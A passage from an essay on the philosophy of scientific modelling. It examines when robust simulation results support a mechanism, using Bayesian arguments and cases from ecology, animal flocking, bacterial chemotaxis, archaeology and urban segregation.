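X can still count against a mechanism that makes it unlikely. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, has a probability of 0.2 and would produce X with a probability of only 0.1. The other three share the remaining 0.8 in the same proportions as before, so A starts at 0.4. Observing X reduces D to about 0.03 and raises A to 0.49. B and C rise by the same factor, so A is no more probable relative to them than it was before.

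If A, B and C have a common core that D lacks, the probability of that core rises from 0.8 to 0.97. Observing a robust result can therefore support the common core without showing which version of it is correct. But this holds only if no other plausible mechanism produces X without the core. For example, the Volterra principle predicts that an insect pest will multiply after spraying. But low doses of some insecticides also make certain pests lay more eggs, which has nothing to do with predators. An ecologist who sees the pest multiply would have to consider both explanations.

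### Whether a family of models can gain credibility

Weisberg, who defends robustness analysis, is more optimistic about what it shows about causes. He argues that if a sufficiently varied group of models share a structure and a result, and we observe that result in the world, it is "very likely that the real-world phenomenon has a corresponding causal structure". Houkes and Vaesen reply that this inference depends on how the modeller chose the group, which they call a model family.

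If the modeller chose the family of models in advance, they must have had some independent reason to think it contained an adequate model. Tests within the family rely on that reason and can't strengthen it. If the modeller instead explored models without restriction, any structure the models share might reflect which ones the modeller happened to try. Some models might also give the same result without sharing any structure, which would leave no common cause to infer.

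Houkes and Vaesen illustrate the problem with research on how new technologies replace old ones. Some of it uses equations that ecologists developed for competing species. In simulations with these equations, Saviotti and Mani (1995) found that when competition is intense, technologies disappear at least as fast as new ones arrive. The result held over a range of growth rates and strengths of competition. Suppose types of mobile phone really do disappear this fast. Competition might be the reason, but other models of the same market rely on buyers who copy one another, and those models might explain the disappearances too. Saviotti and Mani didn't simulate those models, so the robustness of their result is no reason to prefer competition as the explanation.

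Houkes and Vaesen go too far when they write that a family gains no credibility even if all its members share a behaviour that we actually observe. A robustness test can change how much an observation supports the family. Suppose a family of equally plausible models has a 20 percent probability of being right before the observation, and the result has a 25 percent probability if the family is wrong. If half of the family's models give the result, observing it raises the family's probability to 33 percent. If all of them give it, the probability rises to 50 percent.

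But the calculation depended on the 25 percent figure, which no test within the family could have supplied. If the result were certain to occur even if the family were wrong, observing it could not raise the probability that the family is right above 20 percent, however robust the result was.

### Support from a model's other results

A robust result can also gain support from observations of something other than the result itself. In an example from the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin, the theory of continental drift implies that the magnetic poles have moved relative to the land and that the climate of any piece of land has changed. Magnetic stripes in the lava of the ocean floor support the claim about the poles. By supporting the theory, they also indirectly support the claim about climate.

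Models complicate this kind of inference because they include false simplifications, and it is often unclear which assumptions are responsible for which results. Lehtinen (2015) uses a much simplified version of climate modelling to show how robustness tests can help. The result of interest is future warming, which nobody can observe yet. The argument has three steps:

1. An older model reproduces the past rise in surface temperature and predicts future warming, but its Arctic summer sea ice melts too slowly. The success indirectly supports the prediction and the failure counts against it, and nobody knows which should weigh more.
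2. Another model, without the older model's atmosphere and sea-ice components, also predicts warming. So the prediction doesn't depend on those components. This agreement adds no support by itself.
3. A newer model keeps most of the older one's assumptions but has better atmosphere and sea-ice components. It reproduces past temperatures and also gets the ice right, as about a quarter of the models in the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did.

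The ice error now seems to come from components that the warming prediction doesn't depend on, so it counts less against the prediction. The match with past temperatures counts more in its favor, because it seems to come from assumptions the prediction depends on. The robustness test changed how strongly the existing evidence bears on future warming without adding any new temperature readings.

The same kind of test can also reduce confidence. Suppose a model without the old components had predicted warming but still underestimated how fast the ice melted. The error would then seem to come from the assumptions behind the warming prediction. Lehtinen thinks this helps explain why philosophers disagree about robustness, since they may have studied different cases, and robustness may have added support in only some of them.

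A modeller can safely trace an error to particular components only if the components don't interact. Otherwise the modeller may have to try every combination, and 30 components with two versions each have more than a billion combinations. Lehtinen acknowledges that climate models contain thousands of assumptions and that modellers have to settle for far fewer tests.

Most of this argument is about the prediction of warming, not its cause. Lehtinen also cites a finding that is more useful for identifying the cause, which is that models fail to reproduce the past temperature record when they include the sun, volcanoes and other influences but leave out greenhouse gases. This is evidence that P(R | ¬M) is low, where R is the observed warming and M is the greenhouse mechanism. Changing the cloud scheme in a hundred models that all include greenhouse gases could not have provided this evidence.

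### Humps in the counts of species

Ecologists who count every tree in a forest or every coral on a reef can plot how many species are rare, how many are fairly common and how many are very common. They long assumed that such plots have a single hump, but some have two or more.

Vergnon and colleagues (2012) explained the extra humps with a model called emergent neutrality. Its species compete along a single trait, such as body size, and end up in clusters of very similar species separated by gaps. On their interpretation, different clusters survive by using different resources, while the species within a cluster survive together because they are so alike. The model reliably produced extra humps. Vergnon and colleagues argued that the established theories couldn't, and that extra humps in real data were therefore evidence for emergent neutrality. If they were right, the humps would be an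 even better clue than effect Y.

Barabás, D'Andrea and colleagues (2013), in *Emergent neutrality or hidden niches?*, simulated two of the established theories. In their niche model, species with more similar traits compete more strongly. In their neutral model, all individuals compete equally, so chance and immigration determine which species become common. Both models included random births, deaths and arrivals. The neutral community was the same size as a well-studied forest plot in Panama, which has 21,455 trees. They ran each model 100 times and tested whether a curve with two humps fitted the final counts significantly better than a curve with one.

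In both models, about half the runs had extra humps. Barabás and colleagues suggest that ecologists missed them because they looked at the average of many runs, which has a single hump. A real forest is more like one run than like that average.

Suppose that emergent neutrality always produces extra humps, and that it and the niche and neutral theories start out equally probable. If the niche and neutral theories never produced extra humps, one forest with them would rule both out. But if each produces them half the time, that forest raises the probability of emergent neutrality only from 33 to 50 percent, and leaves the other two theories at 25 percent each.

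Data from more forests could improve on this. If five independent forests all had extra humps, the probability of emergent neutrality would rise to 94 percent, whereas a few forests with single humps would count heavily against it. Barabás and colleagues raise a similar question about how regularly the pattern recurs in nature. But if the niche and neutral theories both produce extra humps exactly half the time, no number of forests could distinguish those two theories by this pattern. The estimate of one half is provisional because Barabás and colleagues tried only one immigration rate and one range of competition.

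Several studies had also taken clusters of species with similar traits as evidence for emergent neutrality. Barabás and colleagues produced such clusters in their niche model, where immigration kept replenishing species that were slowly losing to a similar competitor. They also produced apparent clusters in a model with two traits, where the surviving species were spread fairly evenly over the combinations of both traits but seemed to bunch together when only one trait was considered.

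Barabás and colleagues also dispute the mechanism in the emergent neutrality model, which they prefer to call a model of hidden niches. The model adds a limit on each species' growth that depends only on that species' own numbers, and not on the numbers of even its closest neighbours on the trait scale. In nature, such a limit would require some difference between these near-identical species. For example, each might have its own specialised predator, which the other species avoid by having a different coat pattern. If so, the species in a cluster coexist because of a difference that the model leaves out, not because they are alike. Evidently, a model can reproduce a pattern even when its builders misdescribe the mechanism.

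### Twenty million simulated circuits

The rival explanations can be different parameter settings of one set of rules as well as different theories, as in a study by the neuroscientists Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004). They simulated a small circuit whose cells fire in a regular sequence to control part of the stomach in lobsters and crabs, and their model reduced it to three cells. They built more than 20 million circuits by combining different versions of the cells with different connection strengths. They then checked each circuit's rhythm against 15 criteria taken from recordings of real lobsters.

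About 450,000 circuits, or 2.2 percent, met all the criteria. Some of these had almost indistinguishable rhythms even though their cells and connections were very different.

Nearly 98 percent of the circuits failed to produce the rhythm, so it is not a robust result over this whole range of settings. Observing it is therefore informative. If every circuit is equally probable at the start, observing the rhythm rules out nearly 20 million of them and makes each of the others about 45 times more probable. But the remaining circuits are still equally probable, each with a probability of only about one in 450,000.

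A modeller who adjusts a circuit until it produces the right rhythm has found one of these settings, but has little reason to think the animal uses the same one. Averaging the successful settings isn't reliable either. In earlier work on single cells, Golowasch and colleagues (2002) found that a simulated neuron with the average settings of a group of similar neurons could behave differently from the group.

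### The households of Long House Valley

Artificial Anasazi is the Long House Valley simulation for which a program generated new farming rules. Its households grow and store maize, divide, and move. Its builders compared the number of simulated households in each year with estimates from archaeological remains. After they adjusted the parameters, the simulated curve followed the rise and fall of the real population fairly well, although some simulated households remained in the valley after the real ones had all left around 1300. They wrote that their account "goes a long way toward explaining this history".

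In *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, Janssen (2009) rebuilt the model and compared it with a much simpler alternative that has no household behaviour. The alternative sets each year's population equal to the valley's carrying capacity, the number of households the land could feed. The yields were based on reconstructions of past climate and soil, so much of the curve's shape was already in the input data. Janssen found that the good fit depended on two parameters that adjust the carrying capacity, and that the household rules improved the fit only modestly.

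One of the two parameters multiplies every harvest, and the other controls how much harvests vary. With the multiplier at its default value of 1, a plot of average quality in the north of the valley yields 821 kilograms of maize in an ordinary year, slightly more than the 800 kilograms a household needs. Janssen got the best fit with a multiplier of 0.56, which reduces this yield to 460 kilograms, so only plots at least 74 percent better than average can feed a household. When he fitted the carrying capacity alone, with no households, the best multiplier was 0.56 or 0.54, depending on the measure of fit. The parameters that most affected the fit had almost the same values with or without the simulated people.

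The population record is reasonable evidence that food supply limited the population for much of the period, since both versions of the model assume this, but it is weak evidence for the household rules, because a version without them fits the record nearly as well.

To test the fit, Forrest Stonedahl and Uri Wilensky (2010) used a genetic algorithm to search for parameter settings that made the simulated history as different as possible from the real one, while keeping every parameter within 10 percent of its calibrated value. They found settings that changed the simulated history dramatically, and the search exposed a small coding error. A search for the worst case doesn't show how common such settings are. But nobody knows the parameters of a vanished society to within 10 percent, so the calibrated run exaggerates how reliably the household rules lead to the observed history.

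Replacing the household rules gives a similar result. Gunaratne and Garibay ran 20 automatic searches for alternatives to the original rule, in which households move to the nearest available plot. They measured each rule's error against the population record. The lowest published error for the original rule was 733.6, and 15 of the 20 searches found a rule with a lower error.

The winning rules had little in common. Three of them scored between 701.2 and 701.5, but one strongly favoured plots far from the failed farm, another favoured plots close to it, and the third ignored distance and favoured other zones of the valley, good land and neighbours. Chance and small differences in the parameters also affected the scores. Four searches found the same rule, which was simply to move to another zone, but its best scores ranged from 715 to 753.

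Gunaratne and Garibay designed three new rules based on land quality, alone or combined with neighbours or a change of zone, and ran each of them and the original rule 100 times. All three fitted the record significantly better than the original, which is evidence against the idea that households cared only about distance. They conclude that real households most likely looked for better land, and they cite other archaeological studies that point the same way. Those studies are important to the argument because opposite rules fit the population curve almost equally well, so the curve alone can't establish how people chose their farms.

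### Growing a result and explaining it

Joshua Epstein, one of the builders of Artificial Anasazi, has a well-known motto: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." To grow a phenomenon is to produce it in a simulation from the behaviour of individual agents. Taken literally, the motto means that growing a phenomenon is necessary to explain it, not that it is sufficient. Grüne-Yanoff notes in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies* that Epstein calls rules that grow a phenomenon only a "candidate explanation". Yet the team's first paper on the valley stated that a close fit "indicates explanatory power".

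Growing a phenomenon shows that P(R | M) is above zero, and a parameter test can show that it is high, but neither establishes anything about P(R | ¬M). Evans, Grimm and colleagues make the same distinction in *Do simple models lead to generality in ecology?*, where they write that simple demonstration models can at best show that a principle is sufficient for a phenomenon, and don't help to decide whether it is necessary. One of their examples is chaos, in which simple rules with no element of chance produce irregular fluctuations. Because real populations also fluctuate irregularly, chaos seemed a promising explanation, and biologists studied it intensively for 25 years but found few convincing cases. Explanations of these fluctuations now usually combine simple rules with random events.

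The risk is greatest when the output is the only part of the simulation that anyone can check. Grim and colleagues call this "emergence explanation", as opposed to ordinary explanation, where the modeller also knows the starting conditions. In an emergence explanation, both the starting conditions and the mechanism are guesses. The modeller can change either one until the right pattern appears, and the more freedom there is to do this, the less surprising it is that some combination works.

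A close visual match between a simulated pattern and a natural one doesn't confirm the mechanism either. In *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes*, Bokulich (2014) notes that idealised simulations can often produce patterns that look very similar to natural ones, such as the bands of vegetation known as tiger bush. She argues that we must then ask whether the simulation shows how the pattern could have arisen or how it actually did, and adds that philosophers disagree about how to draw this distinction.

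Marchionni and Ylikoski, in *Generative Explanation and Individualism in Agent-Based Simulation*, think even the literal motto is overstated, because people explained social phenomena long before agent-based models existed. They also object that other mechanisms could often have produced the same result, and that a modeller who gets the right output after a lot of tinkering may not understand how the simulation produced it. They agree with the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache, who answered Epstein's motto with their own: "If you don't know how you grew it, you didn't explain it."

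Marchionni and Ylikoski use the example of a simulation of the Marseille fish market by Alan Kirman and Nicolaas Vriend (2001). Buyers in the market are surprisingly loyal to particular sellers, and prices for the same fish differ even though everyone meets in the same place every day. Both patterns appear in the simulation, where buyers and sellers repeat whatever has worked for them. Kirman and Vriend concluded that their model explained the two patterns. Marchionni and Ylikoski regard it only as proof that this kind of learning can produce them, because Kirman and Vriend varied just one condition, the differences among buyers. Without varying other conditions, nobody can say which assumptions matter or what would happen if, for example, the sellers learned more slowly.

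Varying the assumptions would show the modeller how the simulation produces loyalty, which is what Macy and Flache demand. But it would not show why buyers in Marseille are loyal, since they might have some other reason, such as credit or friendship. To judge whether learning is the better explanation, someone would have to find a prediction on which it differs from the alternatives.

Grüne-Yanoff contrasts Artificial Anasazi with computer simulations of car crashes, which he accepts as causal explanations. Engineers divide a car into small cells, measure the properties of each cell's material, and use the laws of motion to calculate how the force of the impact travels through the cells. If the simulated windscreen breaks in the same place as the real one, the engineers can explain the break by tracing the forces that reached that part of the glass. Their confidence in this explanation comes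 mainly from the measurements and the good evidence for the laws, both of which they had before they ran the simulation, rather than from the match.

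## Looking for the mechanism in the real system

Biologists and social scientists rarely have laws as reliable as the ones behind a car-crash simulation, but they can look for a model's mechanism in the real system. They can measure what individuals do, change one part of the system, or check which rival rules reproduce several observed patterns at once.

Animal groups are a good test of these methods because so many rules produce a simulated flock. Craig Reynolds's simulated "boids" of 1987 avoided close neighbours, matched their neighbours' heading and stayed near the group. The Vicsek model of 1995 keeps only the rule of matching headings. *Statistical Physics of Fish Collective Motion* (de Lamo, Miguel and Pastor-Satorras, 2026) gives a form of the model in which each particle moves at a constant speed and keeps turning to the average direction of all particles within a fixed distance,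 with some random error. If the errors are small, the particles end up travelling together.

Other rules can also produce flocking. *Position-Based Flocking for Persistent Alignment without Velocity Sensing* (2026) describes a rule, tested on real robots, that uses only the neighbours' positions. *Learning general pair interactions between self-propelled particles* (2025) describes laboratory particles that flock because they repel and turn away from one another. According to *On the duality between interaction responses and mutual positions in flocking* (Perna, Grégoire and Mann, 2014), almost every published model produces realistic-looking groups at some parameter values.

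### Which neighbours a starling responds to

Most flocking models assumed that a bird responds to every other bird within a fixed distance. *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance* (Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues, 2007) tested this against the alternative that a bird responds to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours, however far away. The team took stereo photographs of starlings over Rome's main railway station ten times a second and worked out the birds' three-dimensional positions in ten flocks of up to 2,600 birds.

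Ballerini and colleagues looked for signs of the birds' responses in how they were arranged, because photographs don't show who is responding to whom. A starling's nearest neighbour was seldom directly ahead of it or behind it. This bias weakened with each successive neighbour. Beyond the sixth or seventh, neighbours were spread evenly in all directions, as they would be if the birds ignored each other.

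The flocks differed in density, which made it possible to separate the two rules. The average distance to the nearest neighbour was 0.68 metres in the densest flock and 1.51 metres in the sparsest. The number of birds within a fixed radius falls with the cube of this distance, and

(1.51/0.68)³ ≈ 11

If starlings respond to all birds within a fixed distance, the bias should extend to about eleven times as many neighbours in the densest flock as in the sparsest. If they respond to a fixed number of birds, it should extend to the same number of neighbours in every flock, but about 2.2 times as far in the sparsest flock as in the densest. Ballerini and colleagues found no significant relation between the number of neighbours and the density, which favours the fixed-number explanation.

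They also simulated a predator attack. Flocks in which each bird responded to neighbours within a fixed distance most often broke into five pieces, whereas flocks in which each bird responded to a fixed number of neighbours most often stayed whole. The simulation suggests why evolution might have favoured a fixed number, but the evidence that starlings use one comes from the photographs.

The figure of six or seven is less certain than the conclusion about density. Herbert-Read, Perna and colleagues, in *Inferring the rules of interaction of shoaling fish*, found that a mosquitofish's turns were as strongly correlated with those of its second and third neighbours as with those of its nearest. But when they fitted a model of how each fish reacted, most of the effect came from the nearest neighbour. A neighbour 15 centimetres ahead produced five times as much acceleration when it was the nearest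 as when it was the second-nearest. The correlations probably arose because fish influence one another in chains. Starlings might also respond directly to fewer than six birds and pass the effect along from bird to bird. Such a chain would still reach a similar number of birds in dense and sparse flocks, so it wouldn't support a rule based on a fixed distance.

### Whether fish match each other's direction

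In *Inferring the structure and dynamics of interactions in schooling fish*, Katz, Tunstrom and colleagues (2011) looked for the alignment rule in real fish. They tracked golden shiners swimming in groups of two and three, and worked out how each fish changed its speed and direction in response to its neighbours' positions and movements. They found "no evidence for explicit matching of body orientation". The fish responded largely by changing speed, and they tended to copy the turns of fish ahead of them. Alignment emerged from attraction and repulsion. The same spatial pattern of responses appeared in groups of 10 and 30.

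Herbert-Read and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about mosquitofish. They filmed groups of two, four and eight fish, in twelve five-minute trials per group size. A fish sped up towards a neighbour more than about 6 centimetres ahead and slowed down if the neighbour was closer. It turned towards the neighbour's position but showed only weak signs of matching the neighbour's direction. A fish that follows another like this ends up facing the same direction about a second later.

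These results count against the Vicsek rule as a description of the two species, even though the rule produces schools that look like theirs. But the method can find rules that aren't there. Perna and colleagues simulated pairs of particles that moved along a common path and did not respond to each other. Each particle had a set position beside, ahead of or behind its partner, and random errors displaced it from that position. When they analysed the tracks as if they came from animals, they found attraction, repulsion and, when one particle was behind the other, a leader and a follower. If the errors persisted for long enough, an apparent alignment response also appeared.

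In real recordings, tracking software can create persistent errors of this kind by assuming that an animal will continue on its course. Perna and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how errors are correlated over time. They also suggest studying moments when animals leave their usual positions, because small corrections to a stable formation provide little evidence of how the group decides where to go.

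Other species do seem to align. Perna and colleagues report that homing pigeons have a strong and explicit alignment response. *Disentangling and modeling interactions in fish with burst-and-coast swimming* (Calovi, Litchinko and colleagues, 2018) found separate alignment and attraction responses in fish that alternate between bursts of swimming and gliding. *Selective social interactions and speed-induced leadership in schooling fish* (Puy, Gimeno and colleagues, 2024) found that fish tend to align with faster neighbours and ignore slower ones. An analysis that averages over all neighbours could easily underestimate such a selective response. In their 2026 review, de Lamo and colleagues treat this selectivity as central, though two of them also worked on the 2024 study.

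The rule can even change within a species. *Behavioural plasticity and the transition to order in jackdaw flocks* reports that jackdaws respond to a fixed number of neighbours when flying to roost, but to neighbours within a certain distance when mobbing a predator. *Gray bats heighten their response to social cues when navigating group flight* reports that bats tended slightly to match their neighbours' headings in open space, but had no detectable tendency to do so when there were obstacles. A measurement therefore supports a model only for the species and circumstances measured.

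### Locusts in a virtual swarm

In the Max Planck Society's *Rewriting the rules of locust swarms*, Iain Couzin, an author of the golden shiner study, calls finding the mechanism "notoriously difficult" because animals in a group constantly influence one another. An experimenter can get around this problem by controlling what one animal sees.

Young desert locusts march in bands before they can fly. Earlier laboratory work had found that they began marching in the same direction once there were enough of them, as the Vicsek model predicts. But crowded locusts were also better aligned, so it was unclear whether an individual was responding to the number of its neighbours or to how well those neighbours were aligned.

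Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues separated the effects of density and order in their 2025 paper, *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts*. They put real locusts in the middle of a projected three-dimensional swarm and varied its density from 1 to 64 locusts per square metre and its order from random to perfectly aligned. Over 421 trials, the real locusts' alignment with the swarm depended strongly on its order but not significantly on its density. When the team reanalysed the earlier data, accounting for the different group sizes, the apparent effect of density disappeared there too.

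They then put a locust between two virtual bands marching side by side in the same direction. In a classical model with attraction and alignment, the pulls from the two sides cancel and the locust marches along with the bands. If locusts have no alignment rule and just head for other locusts, the locust should turn sideways towards one of the bands. The real locusts mostly turned sideways. Because the rival rules predict different directions, this experiment is stronger evidence against an alignment rule than any number of marching bands could be for it.

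Sayin and colleagues favour a model in which the locust's brain represents the directions of its neighbours and settles on one of them. The model predicts that a locust following two virtual locusts will stay between them until they are too far apart, then choose one, and the real locusts did this. The sideways turns alone would also fit simpler rules of pursuit, so the evidence against explicit alignment is stronger than the evidence for this model.

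In these experiments, only the real animal could respond. *Closed-loop real-virtual interactions validate 3D model of social coordination in fish* instead uses virtual fish that interact with the real ones.

### Bacteria with too much or too little of a protein

With bacteria, researchers can change parts of the mechanism itself. *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new random direction. When the concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, rises, the cell tumbles less often. If the concentration then stays at the new level, the tumbling rate returns to its old value within minutes. This is called exact adaptation, and it keeps the cell sensitive to further changes.

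Active receptors on the cell make it tumble, and attractant makes the receptors less active. The enzyme CheR makes receptors more active by adding small chemical tags (methyl groups), and the enzyme CheB removes the tags. In *Robustness in simple biochemical networks* (1997), Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler assumed that CheR works at a constant rate and that CheB removes tags only from active receptors.

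In a simplified version of their model, let A be the total activity of the receptors, v_R the rate at which CheR adds tags, v_B the highest rate at which CheB can remove them, and K a constant. The number of tags stops changing when

v_R = v_B × A/(K + A)

and solving for A gives

A = K × v_R/(v_B − v_R)

The concentration of attractant doesn't appear in this formula, so the activity returns to the same level whatever the concentration. But that level depends on v_R, and therefore on how much CheR the cell has. With K = 1, v_R = 1 and v_B = 3, the activity settles at 0.5. With half as much CheR, it settles at 0.2.

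A normal cell could also adapt exactly by a different mechanism. Suppose CheB removes tags from all receptors, whether active or not, and attractant halves the activity of each tagged receptor. The cell then needs twice as many tagged receptors to restore its total activity. With the same values as before, the number of tagged receptors doubles if the attractant also speeds up CheR by exactly 50 percent. The table shows the predictions under each mechanism for a cell with half the usual amount of CheR.

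| Mechanism | Activity with normal CheR, before attractant and after adapting | Activity with half the CheR, before attractant and after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| CheB acts only on active receptors | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.20 and 0.20 |
| CheB acts on all receptors, with finely tuned rates | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.20 and 0.17 |

Both mechanisms produce exact adaptation in a normal cell, so observing it there doesn't show which one the cell uses. Experimenters can distinguish them by changing the amount of CheR, because adaptation remains exact only under Barkai and Leibler's mechanism.

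In *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis* (1999), Uri Alon and colleagues made this kind of change in living cells. They varied the amount of CheR about a hundredfold and measured tumbling before and after adding attractant. The steady tumbling rate and the time the cells took to adapt varied strongly, but the precision of adaptation did not.

The changes in tumbling rate and adaptation time showed that the extra CheR had affected the mechanism, which makes the unchanged precision of adaptation informative. If nothing had changed, the extra CheR might not have been working, or CheR might have had no role in tumbling. A rival explanation also has to account for all three findings, which is harder than accounting for exact adaptation alone.

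The experiment supports the type of mechanism Barkai and Leibler proposed more than it supports every detail of their model. In 2000, Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues showed that the model uses integral feedback, in which a system keeps correcting itself as long as any error remains. Other chemical arrangements could work in the same way.

In *Validation and invalidation of systems biology models using robustness analysis*, Bates and Cosentino turn this reasoning into a general test. If experiments show that a feature of a living system withstands a disturbance, the same feature in a valid model should withstand a simulated version of that disturbance. They consider this much more demanding than finding one plausible set of parameters that fits the data. In an early application, Morohashi and colleagues compared two models of the cell cycle in frog eggs, and the test detected known weaknesses in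 the older one.

The most robust model isn't necessarily the best. A model of *E. coli* whose tumbling rate never changed would be more robust than Barkai and Leibler's, but Alon's experiment would refute it.

### Trout and six observed patterns

Ecologists often can't change a mechanism directly, but they may know many separate facts about its effects. In pattern-oriented modelling, which Volker Grimm and other ecologists developed, they test rival rules against several such facts at once. A fact that seems like weak evidence by itself, such as fish moving to the edge of a stream during a flood, can help eliminate a rule.

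In *Analysis of habitat-selection rules using an individual-based model* (2002), Steven Railsback and Bret Harvey asked how stream trout decide where to feed. They compared three rules that simulated trout could use to choose among patches of stream that differed in food, current and danger. Under the first, a trout chose the patch where it would grow fastest. Under the second, it chose the patch where it was most likely to survive in the short term. Under the third, it chose the patch that gave it the best chance of surviving the coming months without starving and of growing large enough to breed.

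They tested the rules against six patterns that biologists had seen in real trout:

- Dominant fish take the best feeding places, and others move up when a dominant fish is removed.
- Trout move to the edges of the stream during floods.
- Trout change their habitat when larger competitors are present.
- Trout change their habitat when predatory fish are present.
- Trout use faster water in warmer seasons.
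- Trout change their habitat when food becomes scarce.

Only the forward-looking rule reproduced all six. The simpler rules had trouble with some of them because a trout that considers only growth has no reason to avoid a predator, and one that considers only its immediate survival has little reason to accept more danger when food runs short, since starvation takes weeks.

The six patterns add more evidence the more independent they are. A wrong rule with an even chance of reproducing each pattern has a one in 64 chance of reproducing all six if they are independent. If the patterns instead form three independent pairs, and a rule that reproduces one pattern in a pair always reproduces the other, the chance rises to one in eight. Patterns of different kinds, such as the behaviour of individual fish and seasonal changes, are therefore more useful than six versions of one pattern.

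The comparison covered only three rules, and another might also reproduce all six patterns. Trout surely don't calculate their chances of surviving until autumn. The result supports the claim that they behave as if they weigh food against danger over more than a day, but it doesn't show how they do it.

### What each outcome means

After such a search, the modeller knows whether the mechanism and the result are each present in the target system. The consequences for the model depend on which of the two are present.

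| | Result observed | Result not observed |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism found** | The explanation gains support, but the mechanism may be too weak to matter or may be idle. | Something counteracts the mechanism, its conditions are unmet, or the model is inadequate. |
| **Mechanism not found** | The model may predict well and still explain wrongly. | The model's conditions may simply not apply here. |

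A mechanism can be present in a real system without producing the behavior it is meant to explain. Many animals turn to follow a moving visual scene, and biologists had often supposed that this reflex keeps groups moving together. Sayin and colleagues confirmed that locusts have the reflex, but locusts reared alone showed it slightly more strongly than those reared in groups and still did not align with a virtual swarm. Finding that locusts have the reflex and march together was therefore not enough to show that one causes the other. To find out whether a mechanism produces a result, researchers need to block or vary it and see whether the result changes.

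Golden shiners show the expected result without the expected mechanism. A model with an alignment rule correctly predicts that they will swim in the same direction, but the rule is not why they do. This may not matter until conditions change. For example, if marching locusts followed the Vicsek rule, thinning out a band should eventually make it lose its direction. In Sayin's experiments, locusts aligned with an orderly swarm even when it was very sparse, so a pest controller who relied on the Vicsek model would probably fail to disrupt a band by thinning it out.

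When the mechanism is present but the result doesn't appear, the modeller should check the conditions before rejecting the model. Suppose an ecologist confirms that predators control an insect pest and that a spray kills both. The Volterra principle predicts that the pest will multiply after spraying, but it doesn't. A disease might be keeping pest numbers low, or the dose might be so high that it wipes out the predators and most of the pest, which the same equations allow. If the ecologist can rule out every explanation of this kind, the model is probably wrong.

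Locusts reared alone avoid other locusts and don't march with them. This slightly supports a model of locusts reared in groups, because marching is absent when the attraction that is supposed to cause it is absent.

Failing to find a mechanism is stronger evidence against it when the search was more likely to detect it. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a species has an alignment rule, and that a study never reports a rule that isn't there. Finding no rule lowers the probability to 9 percent if the study would detect a real one 90 percent of the time, but only to 33 percent if it would detect a real one half the time.

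### Why American cities are segregated

The mechanism in Schelling's model is simply that people move when too few of their neighbours are like themselves. Grim and colleagues report that Bruch and Mare, in addition to their argument about thresholds, complained that researchers had rarely compared the model's results with real data on segregation. There is now a good deal of evidence about both segregation and its possible causes.

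Surveys show that many people have such preferences. In 1976, Reynolds Farley and colleagues showed Detroit-area residents drawings of 15-house neighbourhoods. When five of the houses had Black occupants, 73 percent of white respondents said they would not move in, and 41 percent said they would try to move out if their own neighbourhood became like this. Most Black respondents preferred a neighbourhood that was about half Black. By 1992, white respondents had become more accepting, but a majority still said they would not move into the neighbourhood with five Black households.

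These preferences are stronger than the ones that made Schelling's model famous. In the drawing with five Black households, two thirds of the houses were white. An agent in Schelling's model that required half its neighbours to be like itself would have been satisfied there, but most of the white respondents were not. Their preferences were not mild, so for them, at least, we don't need a model of how mild preferences could lead to strong segregation.

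The evidence of discrimination is also strong. In the middle of the twentieth century, contracts that barred Black buyers, along with the policies of lenders and government agencies, kept Black families out of many neighbourhoods regardless of what individual neighbours wanted. Discrimination has since become less open but hasn't disappeared. For a 2012 study by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, pairs of testers, one white and one Black, asked about the same advertised homes in 28 metropolitan areas. Agents mentioned about 17 percent fewer homes to Black buyers than to equally qualified white buyers, and about 11 percent fewer to Black renters than to equally qualified white renters.

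Differences in income explain much less segregation than one might expect. A common measure of segregation is the percentage of one group that would have to move for every neighbourhood to have the same mix. Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton found that in large northern metropolitan areas in 1980, this was about 86 percent for the poorest Black households and about 83 percent for the richest. If income were the main cause, richer Black households should have been much less segregated.

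Separating preferences from organised exclusion is harder, because both produce segregated maps. In *The Rise and Decline of the American Ghetto* (1999), David Cutler, Edward Glaeser and Jacob Vigdor used house prices to tell the two apart. If white residents act together to keep Black families out, Black families should pay more for similar housing, because they are competing for the few homes open to them. If white families simply prefer white neighbourhoods, white families should pay more to live there. The evidence pointed to collective exclusion in the mid-twentieth century, and to individual white families paying more for white neighbourhoods by 1990.

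Schelling's mechanism also predicts tipping, in which a neighbourhood changes quickly once the minority share passes a critical level, but the evidence for this secondary prediction is mixed. David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein (2008) found such critical levels in most of the American cities they studied between 1970 and 2000, typically between 5 and 20 percent. But William Easterly (2009), using data from the same decades, found that white residents left mostly white neighbourhoods at higher rates than mixed ones, the opposite of what he expected from a tipping model.

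The model's place in the table depends on how precisely its mechanism is stated. If the mechanism is that people care about their neighbours' race and move accordingly, researchers have found both it and the segregation. It clearly contributes to segregation today, but so does discrimination, and in the 1950s exclusion might have kept many cities segregated even if every white resident had been willing to live on a mixed street. If the mechanism is that people would be content with an even mix, it doesn't describe many of the white residents of Detroit in 1976, so a model that relies on it reproduces the segregation but is wrong about part of the cause.

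Grim and colleagues defend models of this kind as "sufficiency simulations", which deliberately leave out suspected causes to show that an effect can occur without them. Evidence of discrimination doesn't refute such a demonstration, but the demonstration is no reason to think discrimination was unimportant in American history.

### Adequate for what, and rules too simple to find

In *Model Evaluation* (2020), Wendy Parker argues that a model's adequacy for purpose depends on how well it matches the target system and also on who is using it, how, and in what circumstances. For example, a model that takes a month to run is inadequate for forecasting tomorrow's weather, even if it is accurate.

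A model can therefore be adequate for one purpose but not another. Reynolds's alignment rule is adequate for animating a flock in a film, whatever real birds do, but inadequate for explaining why golden shiners swim in the same direction. Schelling's model may be adequate for warning a city that ending discrimination might not end segregation. To use it this way, the city would need evidence of its residents' present preferences, but not of how the segregation began.

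Some modellers might object that their rules are too idealised to find in the real system, since nobody moves to the nearest vacant square on a grid and no trout maximises a probability. If we had to find an exact copy of the rule, every simple model would fail.

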